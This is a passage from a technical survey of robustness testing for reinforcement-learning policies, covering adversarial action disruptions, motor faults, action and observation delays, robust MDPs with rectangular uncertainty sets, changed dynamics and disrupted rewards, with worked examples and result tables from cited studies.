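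Nie and colleagues used five simulated robots and two simpler control tasks, with at least ten training runs per method. They compared their method with plain training, training with random action noise, and the better of Tessler and colleagues' two models. Their strongest attack learns a separate $Q_{\text{adv}}$ for each finished policy and picks the $\delta$ that minimizes it. Each cell in the table gives the return without disruption, then the return under this attack. Commands ranged from −1 to 1, and the limit $\epsilon$ was 0.15 on Ant and 0.2 on the others.

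| Training | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 5,548 / 719 | 3,953 / 740 | 3,155 / 621 | 9,745 / 2,941 |
| TD3 with action noise | 5,330 / 2,130 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,887 / 778 | 11,167 / 2,902 |
| Tessler and colleagues | 705 / 56 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 2,865 / 806 | 1,461 / 676 |
| Adversary-aware TD3 | 6,228 / 2,853 | 4,725 / 1,172 | 3,618 / 914 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

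Adversary-aware training did best in every column, but under the strongest attack its lead was often small. On Walker2d it beat noise training by 108, but both results had standard errors above 300. Its lead was clearer against a weaker attack that minimizes the ordinary $Q$, where it scored 4,006 on Walker2d and noise training scored 3,189. With PPO as the base algorithm, the method also helped under the strongest attack, raising the return on Hopper from 1,473 to 2,575.

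Testing with random errors again revealed little about the worst case. On Walker2d, random errors of up to 0.2 reduced plain TD3's return by less than 1%, while the strongest attack reduced it by 81%.

The low scores for Tessler and colleagues' robustness models on Ant and HalfCheetah may be partly due to the settings or the base algorithm rather than the models themselves. The original method built on DDPG, and Nie and colleagues used the settings recommended for it, which had been tuned on Hopper.

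The method increased training time on Walker2d from 1.9 hours to 5.4 for the same number of steps, mostly because of the search for $\delta$. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only continuous actions and assumed that $\epsilon$ stays fixed throughout an episode, although the size of real errors may vary. They did test a policy trained at $\epsilon = 0.2$ on other values. On Walker2d under the strongest attack, it scored 4,099 at 0.1, compared with 2,492 for plain TD3. At 0.4, both policies performed poorly, scoring 351 and 95 respectively.

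*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* adjusts the strength of the attack to how critical each state is, rather than using a fixed limit, so that the agent can still solve the task. With moderate settings, this worked better than training with a fixed or random strength.

### Clipping, offsets and opposition

A policy network can output a command outside the motor's limits, and the software then clips it. Suppose the limits are −1 and 1, the policy outputs 1.3, and a disruption of 0.2 opposes the command. The result depends on the order of the two operations:

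$$\text{before clipping:}\quad \operatorname{clip}(1.3 - 0.2) = \operatorname{clip}(1.1) = 1.0$$

$$\text{after clipping:}\quad \operatorname{clip}(1.3) - 0.2 = 1.0 - 0.2 = 0.8$$

The disruption has no effect on commands of 1.2 or more if it is applied before clipping, so a policy that habitually outputs large commands can pass the test without being robust to a weaker motor. The disruption should come before clipping to simulate an error in the software that sends commands, and after clipping to simulate a loss in the motor. Chen and colleagues include both orders, with an opposition of 0.20 before clipping and 0.10 after it. Because the order matters, a larger opposition does not always make the test harsher.

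Noise added after clipping can push a command past the limit. If the simulator then clips a second time, even noise with a mean of zero can shift the average executed command. For example, when the command is at an upper limit of 1.0, uniform noise between −0.2 and 0.2 lowers the executed command by 0.05 on average, because the second clipping removes all the upward noise.

Opposing the chosen command is simple and needs no access to the policy's weights, but it is not necessarily the worst disruption. If a robot is about to overshoot its target, a weaker command may help. For tasks with two-dimensional commands, Chen and colleagues also rotate the command without changing its size, and at 90 degrees none of the force acts in the direction the agent chose. They note that these attacks have no common measure of distance from the nominal action, so the levels they assign to the attacks do not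 form a true scale of strength.

A constant offset also behaves differently from fresh noise. Suppose a cart's distance from its target is $x$, the policy commands $a = -0.5x$, and each step adds the command and an offset $c$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.5\,x_t + c$$

The cart settles at $x = 2c$, where the command cancels the offset. With $c = 0.05$, it stays 0.1 from the target. Noise redrawn at each step with a standard deviation of 0.05 leaves the cart on target on average, with a spread of about 0.058.

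A policy with memory can find this offset without a reference point, which it would need for an offset in a sensor. Given the nominal dynamics, it can compute $c$ after one step in this example by subtracting the predicted movement from the actual movement.

### Weak, saturated and dead motors

Motor faults can look alike at one command and differ at another. The table gives the executed command for two requests.

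| Fault | Command 0.5 | Command 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak motor, 60% of normal torque | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Saturated motor, at most 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Opposition of 0.2, after clipping | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| No power | 0 | 0 |

A policy that never commands more than 0.5 is unaffected by the saturated motor but may fail with the weak one. A locked joint does not fit in the table, because it stays in place whatever the command, whereas a joint without power swings freely.

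The result also depends on which signal the tester changes. In many walking robots, the policy outputs a target position for each joint, and a separate controller turns the target into torque. Suppose a joint is at 0.5 radians and its target is also 0.5. Halving the torque changes little, since the joint needs only enough torque to stay where it is. Halving the target to 0.25 makes a healthy motor drive the joint away from the 0.5 radians the policy output.

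In each training episode, *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) picks a joint and a starting time at random, then multiplies that joint's torque by a factor between 0 and 1 from that time until the episode ends. Training starts with a partial loss of torque. If the robot still follows its target speed well and does not fall, the factor for that joint drops, eventually to 0. Because the starting time is uniformly distributed, the robot has no fault for half of a full episode on average. A tester who uses the same schedule should therefore report performance after the fault separately.

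*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) points out that earlier methods often treat a fault as one of a few categories, such as a locked joint or an unpowered motor. A policy that has passed tests on only these faults may not cope with a motor that gradually weakens.

Tests also differ in whether the policy receives a diagnosis of which motor has failed. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) uses a fault diagnosis to switch between specialized parts of a policy, which consistently worked better than a single general policy of similar size. *FT-WBC* (2026) instead estimates the fault from the robot's recent history. If the tester supplies the correct diagnosis, the test doesn't measure how much a late or wrong diagnosis would hurt performance.

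### A fixed action delay

If the motors execute each command $m$ steps late, so that $\tilde a_t = a_{t-m}$, then the next state depends on an earlier command. The Markov property fails because that command appears in neither the current state nor the current action.

In this example, the corridor robot's wheels never slip, and the robot has to execute "stop" in cell 4 to dock. The obvious policy is to drive right in cells 1 to 3, stop in cell 4 and drive left in cell 5. With a delay of one step, the robot arrives in cell 4 with another "right" pending. It rolls on to cell 5 and executes "stop" there. It then drives left, passes through cell 4 again and executes "stop" in cell 3. It repeats this cycle until the episode ends.

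The solution is to add the queue of pending actions to the state:

$$x_t = (s_t,\; a_{t-m}, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

At each step, the environment executes the oldest action in the queue, the others move up, and the new action joins the end. The transition probabilities are therefore

$$\Pr(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_{t-m}) \quad \text{if } x_{t+1} = (s_{t+1},\, a_{t-m+1}, \dots, a_t)$$

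and 0 for any other queue. The reward is $r(s_t, a_{t-m})$. Everything on the right-hand side is in $x_t$ or $a_t$, so older history adds no information and the Markov property holds again. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) gives this construction, and *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) proves that a policy on the augmented state produces the same process of states and rewards as it does in the delayed environment.

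For the corridor robot, the queue contains one action, and the best choice in cell 3 depends on that action. If "right" is pending, the robot should choose "stop", which it will execute in cell 4. If "stop" is pending, it should choose "right".

The number of augmented states is $|\mathcal S| \times |\mathcal A|^m$. The corridor has 15 with a delay of one step and 295,245 with a delay of ten. A neural network's input grows by only one action per step of delay, and the network works without a table of every augmented state. For Hopper, which has three motors, a two-step delay adds six numbers to the eleven in its observation.

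Even with the queue, the delay causes some loss. If the wheels slip on one attempt in ten, a robot in cell 3 with "right" pending will be in cell 4 at the next step with probability 0.9. If the robot chooses "stop" now and the wheels then slip, "stop" will be the wrong action, and the robot cannot take it back. A tester who adds a delay to a frozen policy without a queue or memory measures this unavoidable loss together with the harm from missing information. Comparing that policy with one trained with the queue helps to separate the two.

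### Delayed observations and random delays

If the sensor is delayed instead, the agent sees $s_{t-\Delta}$ at time $t$, but its actions take effect immediately. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the agent can use the same kind of augmented state, which consists of the last observed state followed by the actions whose outcomes it has not yet seen.

$$x_t = (s_{t-\Delta},\; a_{t-\Delta}, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

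The difference is that the agent no longer knows the current state and has to predict it. If it last saw cell 3 and has since driven right, it is in cell 4 with probability 0.9 and in cell 3 with probability 0.1. This belief also gives the expected reward, as *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) sets out:

$$r_\Delta(x_t, a_t) = \sum_s b(s \mid x_t)\, r(s, a_t)$$

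A late sensor is an observation disruption, but it does not cause the problem that Zhang and colleagues found. A fixed delay follows a known rule, so the augmented problem is an ordinary MDP and has an optimal policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), that policy is also optimal in the original delayed problem.

When the delay is random, the agent also needs to know how old its information is. Suppose the last reading was "1" and the last two commands were both "right". The robot is probably in cell 2 if the reading is one step old, and in cell 3 if it is two steps old. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) therefore adds the current observation delay and action delay to the state. The queue has to be as long as the largest possible total of the two. If the delays are constant, these two numbers add no information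 and can be left out.

Without timestamps, the agent can't tell how old a reading is, so it faces a POMDP. *Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) describes three families of methods for delays. One adds past actions to the state, another predicts the current state with a model, and the third handles random or hidden delays by correcting the learning updates or planning with learned internal states. If the delay has a known maximum, a designer can also hold each reading until it is that old. This makes the delay constant, but the agent then always acts on information as old as the maximum delay.

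For Hopper, Chen and colleagues sample an action delay of zero or one step at the start of each episode and keep it fixed throughout. A policy with memory could therefore infer the delay from when its actions take effect.

How the simulator implements delays also matters. Chen and colleagues delay Hopper's observations by as little as 2 milliseconds, a quarter of a control step. They interpolate between recorded observations because rounding to whole steps would remove this delay. Their action delay uses whole steps and fills the empty queue with the first command, so that command takes effect immediately and the delay begins with the second. If the queue started with zeros, the motors would have no command at the start of the episode, which could make a balancing robot fall.

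## Testing a policy on changed transition dynamics

Suppose the corridor robot's sensor and motors work normally, but nobody knows how slippery the floor will be. On the nominal floor, one attempt in ten to drive right fails. On the real floor it could be as many as four in ten. A *robust Markov decision process* describes this kind of problem. It replaces the single transition function of an ordinary MDP with an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ of possible ones, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return:

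$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal P} \; \mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed how to solve many such problems at little more than the cost of ordinary ones. (Both published journal versions in 2005.) Let $\mathcal P(s,a)$ be the set of next-state distributions that are possible when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The best worst-case value then satisfies

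$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big\}$$

This is the Bellman equation for the best policy, with an added minimum over next-state distributions. If $\gamma < 1$, applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to the solution, as it did for the observation adversary, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

### One backup by hand

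Suppose action A earns 1, then leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.2. Action B earns 1 and always leads to a state worth 7.5. The discount factor is 0.9. An adversary may shift up to 0.1 of probability between A's outcomes, and does the most harm by shifting it from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0. The adversary cannot change B's transition.

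| Action | Nominal value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 + 0.9\,(0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0) = 8.2$ | $1 + 0.9\,(0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0) = 7.3$ |
| B | $1 + 0.9 \times 7.5 = 7.75$ | $7.75$ |

A is better under the nominal calculation and B under the robust one. Choosing B instead of A loses 0.45 if the nominal probabilities are right and gains 0.45 in the worst case. The two actions are equally good when the adversary can move 0.05 of the probability, so the choice depends on how large a change the designer allows for.

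In a full problem, worst-case backups also determine the values of the next states, so the losses accumulate. If the adversary could reduce the value by 0.9 at every step, as it does at A, the total loss would be $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$.

A robust policy can improve the worst-case return while losing little of the nominal return. In Iyengar's simulations of deciding when to stop a random process, the robust policy lost about 15% of the nominal return when the uncertainty set was large enough to contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence. Its worst-case return was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical states.

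### What rectangularity assumes

The robust Bellman equation relies on *(s,a)-rectangularity*, the assumption that the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other. The problem then splits into many small minimizations like the one above. Without this assumption, a harmful change in cell 1 may rule out another in cell 3, so the adversary has to consider all the cells together. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) notes that for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is efficient on every instance. For such sets, the best policy may also need to randomize and remember the whole history. With (s,a)-rectangularity, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and uses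 only the current state.

The assumption can be too pessimistic when one unknown cause affects many states. Suppose the robot has to move three cells to the right and then three cells back. The floor slopes in an unknown direction. A move uphill succeeds with probability 0.6 and a move downhill with probability 0.9. Whichever way the floor slopes, the trip takes $3/0.6 + 3/0.9 \approx 8.3$ steps on average. A rectangular adversary can make both directions uphill, so its worst case is 10 steps. If a flat detour always took 9 steps, the robust policy would choose it, even though it takes about 0.7 more steps on average than the direct trip for either slope.

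The same thing can happen over time. Iyengar describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and first reveals whether it is green, then later its colour. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the proportions. But a rectangular adversary can assume that all 60 are green at the first stage and that all 60 are blue at the second, which lowers the chance of red to $1/3 \times 1/3 = 1/9$.

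A weaker assumption, *s-rectangularity*, lets the adversary choose transition probabilities separately for each state but not for each action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with a good state and a bad one. The first action leads to the good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. If the adversary can pick a different $p$ for each action, it can make both always lead to the bad state. If both actions share the same $p$, an agent that picks one at random reaches the good state half the time. An agent that always picks the same action could still reach the bad state every time, so the best policy has to be random. Ho and colleagues say that s-rectangular sets typically lead to better policies, and their algorithms often solve these problems only a logarithmic factor more slowly than ordinary MDPs.

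However, s-rectangularity would not help with the sloping floor. The state has to record whether the robot is on its way out or back, so "cell 2, outward" and "cell 2, returning" are different states, and the adversary can still tilt the floor differently in each. An alternative, *r-rectangularity*, ties the transitions in different states to a small number of shared factors. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that neither s- nor r-rectangularity is a special case of the other.

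Rectangularity also lets the adversary choose a new distribution every time the agent returns to a state. Iyengar considers this reasonable for road traffic, where conditions may have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, but less so for a fast data network. Iyengar proves that in a discounted problem without a time limit, a frozen policy that uses only the current state has the same worst case whether the adversary must keep its choice or can change it. A tester can therefore look for a single worst transition function. A policy with memory could do better against a fixed transition function, because it could learn the function.

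### Setting the size of the uncertainty set

The set can come from data. If $\hat p$ is the observed distribution after $n$ attempts at an action, Iyengar's set contains every $p$ with

$$D_{KL}(p \,\Vert\, \hat p) \le \frac{\chi^2}{2n}$$

where $\chi^2$ is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are possible next states. Suppose the robot slips on 10 of 100 attempts to drive right. There are two outcomes, so the 95% quantile is 3.84 and the limit is 0.019. The set then includes slip rates up to about 16%. With 100 slips in 1,000 attempts, it includes rates up to about 12%.

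A set of this kind accounts for errors in the estimate, but not for changes after data collection. The sloping floor, where 40% of attempts fail, is far outside both sets. A designer who expects such a change has to use knowledge of the building to add it to the set, and a claim of "95% confidence" would then no longer apply.

### Fixed changes, drift, pushes and moved objects

Dynamics disruptions also differ in what happens after they begin.

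| Change | Example | Effect on the transition function |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed change | The floor slopes | Differs from $P^0$ in the same way at every step |
| Drift | The wheels wear down | Moves gradually away from $P^0$ |
| Sudden push | Someone kicks the robot back one cell | Differs from $P^0$ briefly, then returns to it |
| Direct change of state | Someone leaves a box in cell 2 before the start | None, if the state includes the positions of boxes |

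After a push or a direct change of state, the robot's actions have their usual effects, so the test measures whether the policy acts well from an unusual state. A fixed change to the dynamics alters what the actions do for the rest of the episode. A walking robot might recover from every push on a normal floor but fall over on ice without being pushed. If the dynamics drift as the robot wears, the result depends on how long the test lasts, and the Markov property fails unless the state includes the amount of wear.

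### Three ways to train for changed dynamics

In Pinto and colleagues' robust adversarial reinforcement learning, an adversary applies forces to the agent, and the uncertainty set consists of the next states these forces can produce. These can include the effects of other physical changes, such as a change in mass. Suppose a 2-kilogram cart on a frictionless level track has a motor that pushes with up to 10 newtons. If the cart's mass rises to 2.5 kilograms, its greatest acceleration falls from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the same as if a 2-newton force opposed the motor on the original cart. An adversary limited to 2 newtons can therefore reproduce the effect of the added mass. It can also push the cart when the motor is off, which a change in mass cannot do. As with ATLA, training prepares the policy only for adversaries like the one it faced.

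A second method, *domain randomization*, trains the policy in simulators with randomly chosen masses, friction and other physical parameters. The parameters usually stay fixed for a whole episode, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular, and a floor's slope cannot change direction halfway through. The usual objective is the average return rather than the worst. Suppose one policy returns −3 on nine floors and −50 on a tenth, while another returns −8 on all ten. The averages are −7.7 and −8, so this training favours the first policy, even though it fails on the tenth floor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, also point out that such policies may fail outside the range of parameters they trained on.

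The third approach is to change the value update. A real robot's designer rarely knows the full set $\mathcal P(s,a)$, so some methods take the next state $s'$ that occurred and look for the worst state near it:

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{\lVert \hat s - s' \rVert \le \epsilon} V(\hat s)$$

The uncertainty set here contains every transition that moves the next state by at most $\epsilon$. Chen, Liu and colleagues compare it with a *Wasserstein* set, which limits how far probability has to travel, on average, to turn one distribution into another. They note that the two sets may differ when transitions are random. For example, if there are two equally likely next states, an adversary with an average limit of $\epsilon$ could move one of them by $2\epsilon$ and leave the other alone. The formula above does not allow for that. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics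 Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states that the two sets are equivalent without mentioning this exception, so it is safest to read its guarantee as assuming a limit on every outcome rather than on the average.

The worst nearby value is approximately $V(s') - \epsilon \lVert \nabla V(s') \rVert_1$ if each part of the state can move by up to $\epsilon$. For example, if the value changes by 3 per unit of one reading and 2 per unit of another, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 lowers it by 0.5. Robustness here amounts to adding a penalty, or *regularizer*, to the ordinary update. Ho and colleagues describe a more general equivalence between robustness and regularization, from Derman and colleagues (2021), that makes robust problems almost as quick to solve as ordinary ones. Its uncertainty set can include "probabilities" that are negative or do not add up to 1, so the policies may be too cautious.

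| Method | Changes in the uncertainty set | When they can vary | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force adversary | Forces up to a limit at chosen points | Every step | Worst return the adversary finds |
| Randomized parameters | Parameters within a chosen range | Usually once per episode | Average return |
| Worst nearby next state | Shifts of the next state by up to $\epsilon$ | Every step | Approximate worst return |

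### Blocked routes and scattered obstacles

Some regularizers reward variety instead of penalizing steep values. *Policy entropy* measures how random the agent's choice of action is in each state, while *state entropy* measures how evenly the agent visits different states. Suppose two equally short routes lead to a goal. A policy with high policy entropy may follow only one of them, with small random detours, whereas rewarding state entropy favors using both, so the agent still succeeds some of the time if a wall blocks one.

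*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) tests policies on changed transition dynamics in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The agents learned to cross an empty grid from the top left to the bottom right. For each regularizer, the researchers used the greatest strength that reduced nominal performance by less than 5%. They then added obstacles and ran 200 test episodes for each of 25 training runs.

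When a large wall blocked part of the grid, the agents with state entropy did clearly better than those with policy entropy or no regularizer. When small obstacles were scattered over the whole grid, both regularizers helped, policy entropy slightly more. State entropy also did better in Pusher, where a robot arm has to push a puck to a goal, when a wall stood between the puck and the goal. The agents with state entropy also used some policy entropy to keep training stable, so these tests show the benefit of adding state entropy to policy entropy.

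The theory only partly supports this. Ashlag and colleagues prove a lower bound on the worst-case return, but it covers only changes that leave the agent's distribution of visited states fairly similar. If a wall occupies cells that the agent used to visit, the agent can never enter them, so the bound does not cover the change under any finite limit on the difference between the distributions. The bound therefore does not explain the result with large walls.

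No regularizer that depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics can exactly equal the loss from the worst transition function for every reward function. If every step earns the same reward, changing the dynamics cannot affect the return, so the regularizer would have to be zero for every policy. Because it does not depend on the rewards, it would also be zero when changing the dynamics does reduce the return.

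State entropy is also hard to estimate. With $n$ sampled trajectories and $D$ state variables, the error of the usual estimator shrinks like $n^{-1/D}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for the return. When $D = 10$, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data for state entropy, but only 4 times as much for the return. Researchers therefore often measure entropy over only a few variables. In Pusher, agents that estimated state entropy from few trajectories were sometimes less robust than agents trained with policy entropy alone. Their nominal performance hardly changed, so a tester would not have noticed the problem without adding the wall.

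### Smoothing the value estimate

PPO learns a value estimate, called the *critic*, alongside the policy. Chen, Liu and colleagues changed the critic in two ways. They searched for the worst state near each next state in ten small steps, and they penalized the critic for changing steeply between nearby states, to keep its *Lipschitz constant* (a limit on how steeply a function can change) low. The penalty should prevent a few steep errors in the critic from making the worst case look far worse than it is. But it does not smooth the true value, which is steep near a cliff edge.

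They trained policies for Ant on nominal dynamics, then multiplied its mass and friction by factors between 0.2 and 1.8, in an 11-by-11 grid with the nominal environment at the centre. The table gives the lowest average return at different distances from the centre, counted in grid steps, for $\epsilon = 0.003$. At 5 steps, at least one of the two factors is 0.2 or 1.8. Each result is an average over four training runs.

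| Training | Nominal | 3 steps away | 5 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6,340 | 4,993 | 4,005 |
| Worst nearby state, from the gradient | 5,700 | 4,236 | 3,419 |
| Worst nearby state, by search | 5,998 | 4,714 | 3,764 |
| Search and smooth critic | 6,985 | 5,539 | 4,223 |

The method with a smooth critic had the highest return at every distance, but its lead over PPO shrank from 645 in the nominal environment to 219 at the edge of the grid. At the edge, it kept 60% of its nominal return, while PPO kept 63%. On Ant, smoothing seems to have produced a better policy overall rather than one that loses less when the dynamics change. Without smoothing, both robust updates did worse than PPO at every distance.

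The results also depended on $\epsilon$. At 0.005, the full method was worse than PPO throughout. At 0.01, its nominal return was 3,076, compared with 181 without smoothing, so smoothing limited the damage from a set that was too large.

On Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, the evidence for robustness is better. PPO and the full method at $\epsilon = 0.003$ both scored about 498 in the nominal environment. At the edge of the grid, the full method scored 357 and PPO scored 223. However, the full method scored only 143 there at $\epsilon = 0.005$ and 314 at 0.007, so some of the difference may be chance.

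The researchers also trained policies in simulation for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They changed the friction and added or removed up to 4.5 kilograms. For a bounding gait, one smoothing strength raised the nominal score from PPO's 11.3 to 14.2 but cut the score under the harshest changes from 9.0 to 3.1. Testing only mild changes would have favored the policy that did worse under harsh ones. On the physical robot with a load of 2 or 4 kilograms, the smoothed policy moved more smoothly in all six tests and followed the commanded speed more closely in three.

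### Learning from recorded data with different dynamics

In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try out actions itself. There may be few recordings from the robot that will use the policy, but many from a simulator or a similar robot. Qiao and colleagues tested whether a policy trained on such a mixture would still work if the dynamics changed again after training. For Hopper, they combined recordings from the normal robot and a version with restricted joints. The resulting policy lost 41% of its score under a medium change to the joints and 72% under a hard one. It lost more when they kept only a tenth of the recordings from the normal robot.

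The DROCO method applies the ordinary value update to recordings from the target robot and a worst-case update to the other recordings. It trains several models of the target's dynamics to predict the next state and uses the prediction with the lowest value. This set of predictions adapts to how much the models disagree, but it can miss the true worst case if the models all make the same mistake. Always taking the lowest value can also make the estimates too low, so DROCO adjusts the strength of the penalty.

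In the unchanged target environment, DROCO scored best on 9 of 16 combinations of robot and data quality. Its total score was 1,105, compared with 970 for the next best method, OTDF. Qiao and colleagues then changed the dynamics after training. The table gives results for HalfCheetah, using expert recordings and a source robot with restricted joints. IGDF is the method from the Hopper experiment. In the last column, an adversary shifts each next state to a nearby one with the lowest estimated value.

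| Method | Score without changes | Loss, mild change in body shape | Loss, adversary at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROCO | 67.4 | 42% | 38% |
| OTDF | 79.6 | 62% | 74% |
| IGDF | 47.6 | 79% | 84% |

OTDF scored higher than DROCO without changes, so percentage losses alone could exaggerate DROCO's advantage. When the percentages are converted back into scores, DROCO is still ahead, with about 39 to OTDF's 30 after the change in body shape and 42 to 21 against the adversary. DROCO lost only 19% under a mild change to the joints, a kind of change already in its source data. It lost more under a change in body shape, which suggests that some of its robustness comes from having a particular kind of change in that data.

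### Objects in unfamiliar places

An *environmental state perturbation* changes the objects around the agent before the episode starts, but not the sensors, motors or physical rules. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) requires that the new arrangement could arise from the normal starting state. This limit depends on what the change means, since moving a cup by a metre may change thousands of pixels and still be an ordinary event.

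The test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup. One policy controlled both cooks. Before the game began, the adversary could make up to three changes. Each change put an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot. The adversary used the policy's gradients to estimate which changes would make the policy least likely to take its usual actions. The table gives average scores for two of the six kitchen layouts with the normal start, with random changes and with the adversary's changes.

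| Training | Cross | Double Rings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, extended | 400 / 36 / 5 | 325 / 54 / 39 |
| RADIAL, a defence against small input changes | 288 / 48 / 51 | 205 / 44 / 15 |
| Varied starting states | 392 / 173 / 91 | 304 / 176 / 154 |
| Boosted adversarial training | 460 / 279 / 196 | 373 / 190 / 138 |

Random changes alone cut the ordinary policy's score in the Cross kitchen by 91%, whereas random sensor noise did little harm in the Ant tests. A misplaced onion does not average out as sensor noise can, and it may put the policy in a situation that did not occur in training. Wang and Liu found that random changes did more harm when they excluded arrangements the agent had often seen. A tester can therefore learn a lot from random changes here without building an adversary.

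An agent that scores almost nothing has little to learn from, so their defence, *boosted adversarial training* (BAT), first trains the policy by imitation to act in the changed kitchens roughly as it did in the normal one. The agent then trains with ordinary reinforcement learning from a mixture of normal, random and adversarial starts. BAT also improved the score with a normal start.

Training on the same mixture without the imitation phase also helped a great deal. Against the adversary, BAT was far ahead in the Cross kitchen, but varying the starting state did slightly better in Double Rings, by about one standard error. This method is simple, so it makes a good baseline for more elaborate defences. RADIAL's results are also informative because it limits the harm from tiny changes to many inputs, whereas an onion on a counter is a large change to a few.

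## Training on disrupted rewards

If the corridor robot's docking switch jams after training, the reported reward is 0 instead of −1 at every step. The robot still drives to the dock as before, because its policy takes only the position reading as input. But if the switch jams during training, the robot may never learn to dock.

False rewards harm an agent while it is learning, so a test has to disrupt rewards during training. Chen and colleagues normally train the agent on the nominal task and introduce disruptions only when testing the frozen policy. For reward disruptions, they instead train the agent on disrupted rewards and test the finished policy in the nominal environment.

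The exception is a frozen policy that takes past rewards as input. In the three-state example from the section on observations, one agent ignored its sensor, stayed for one step and moved once if it had earned nothing. A single false report of 0 in state 3 would make this agent move to state 1 and stay there, earning nothing.

A tester also has to know whether a disrupted reward is a false report or a real change in the task, such as a new charge for electricity. An agent that receives −2 for a step instead of −1 cannot tell from the rewards alone which has happened. Unlike a false report, a real change can lower the true return of a frozen policy even when the policy's actions stay the same.

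### Which errors change the best policy

Let $b(s,a)$ be the average error in the reported reward when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. With enough data, an agent that learns from the reports will find the policy with the highest *reported* return, which is

$$\tilde J(\pi) = J(\pi) + \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, b(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the true return. If the second term is the same for every policy, the errors do not change which policy is best. The table applies this to the corridor robot, starting from cell 1 on the level floor.

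| Change to the reported reward | Best policy according to the reports | Its true return |
|---|---|---|
| None | Drive to the dock | −3.33 |
| Zero-mean noise | Drive to the dock | −3.33 |
| Add 0.5 to every step | Drive to the dock | −3.33 |
| Add 2 to every step | Never dock | −50 |
| Report 0 for "stop" in cell 3 | Drive to cell 3 and stop there | −50 |
| Add 3 for each move towards the dock | Drive back and forth | About −50 |
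| Add 1 for each move towards the dock and subtract 1 for each move away | Drive to the dock | −3.33 |

Zero-mean noise that is independent of the state and action leaves every expected reward unchanged but slows learning. Suppose two actions have true rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The learner needs 200 samples of each action before the difference of 0.1 is twice its standard error. Doubling the noise's standard deviation raises this to 800.

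The average error has to be zero for each state and action, because errors that cancel only over the whole run can still favour one action. It also has to be zero after any processing. Many programs, for example, clip rewards to between −1 and 1, which shifts the average near the limit, as it does with motor commands. If the true reward is 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the average clipped reward to about 0.80.

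An error that favours one action can reverse the agent's choice. If the reported reward for the second action above is 0.2 too high, that action appears to be worth 1.1, and more data makes the agent more certain of the wrong answer.

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step changes the expected return by $c$ times the expected episode length. If all episodes have the same length, this affects every policy equally. But the corridor robot's episode ends when it docks. With $c = 2$, each step appears to earn 1, so the robot maximizes its disrupted return by avoiding the dock for all 50 steps.

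The last row of the table is an example of *potential-based shaping*. The designer assigns each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, here minus the distance to the dock, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward. Over an episode, the added terms cancel except for the first:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The result depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. This holds only if the potential counts as zero when the episode ends, including when the robot runs out of time. A bonus without the matching penalty can change some policies' returns more than others. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the dock, a round trip between cells 2 and 3 gains 3 and loses 2.22 on average, so the robot gains reward by repeating it.

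### Correcting misreported rewards

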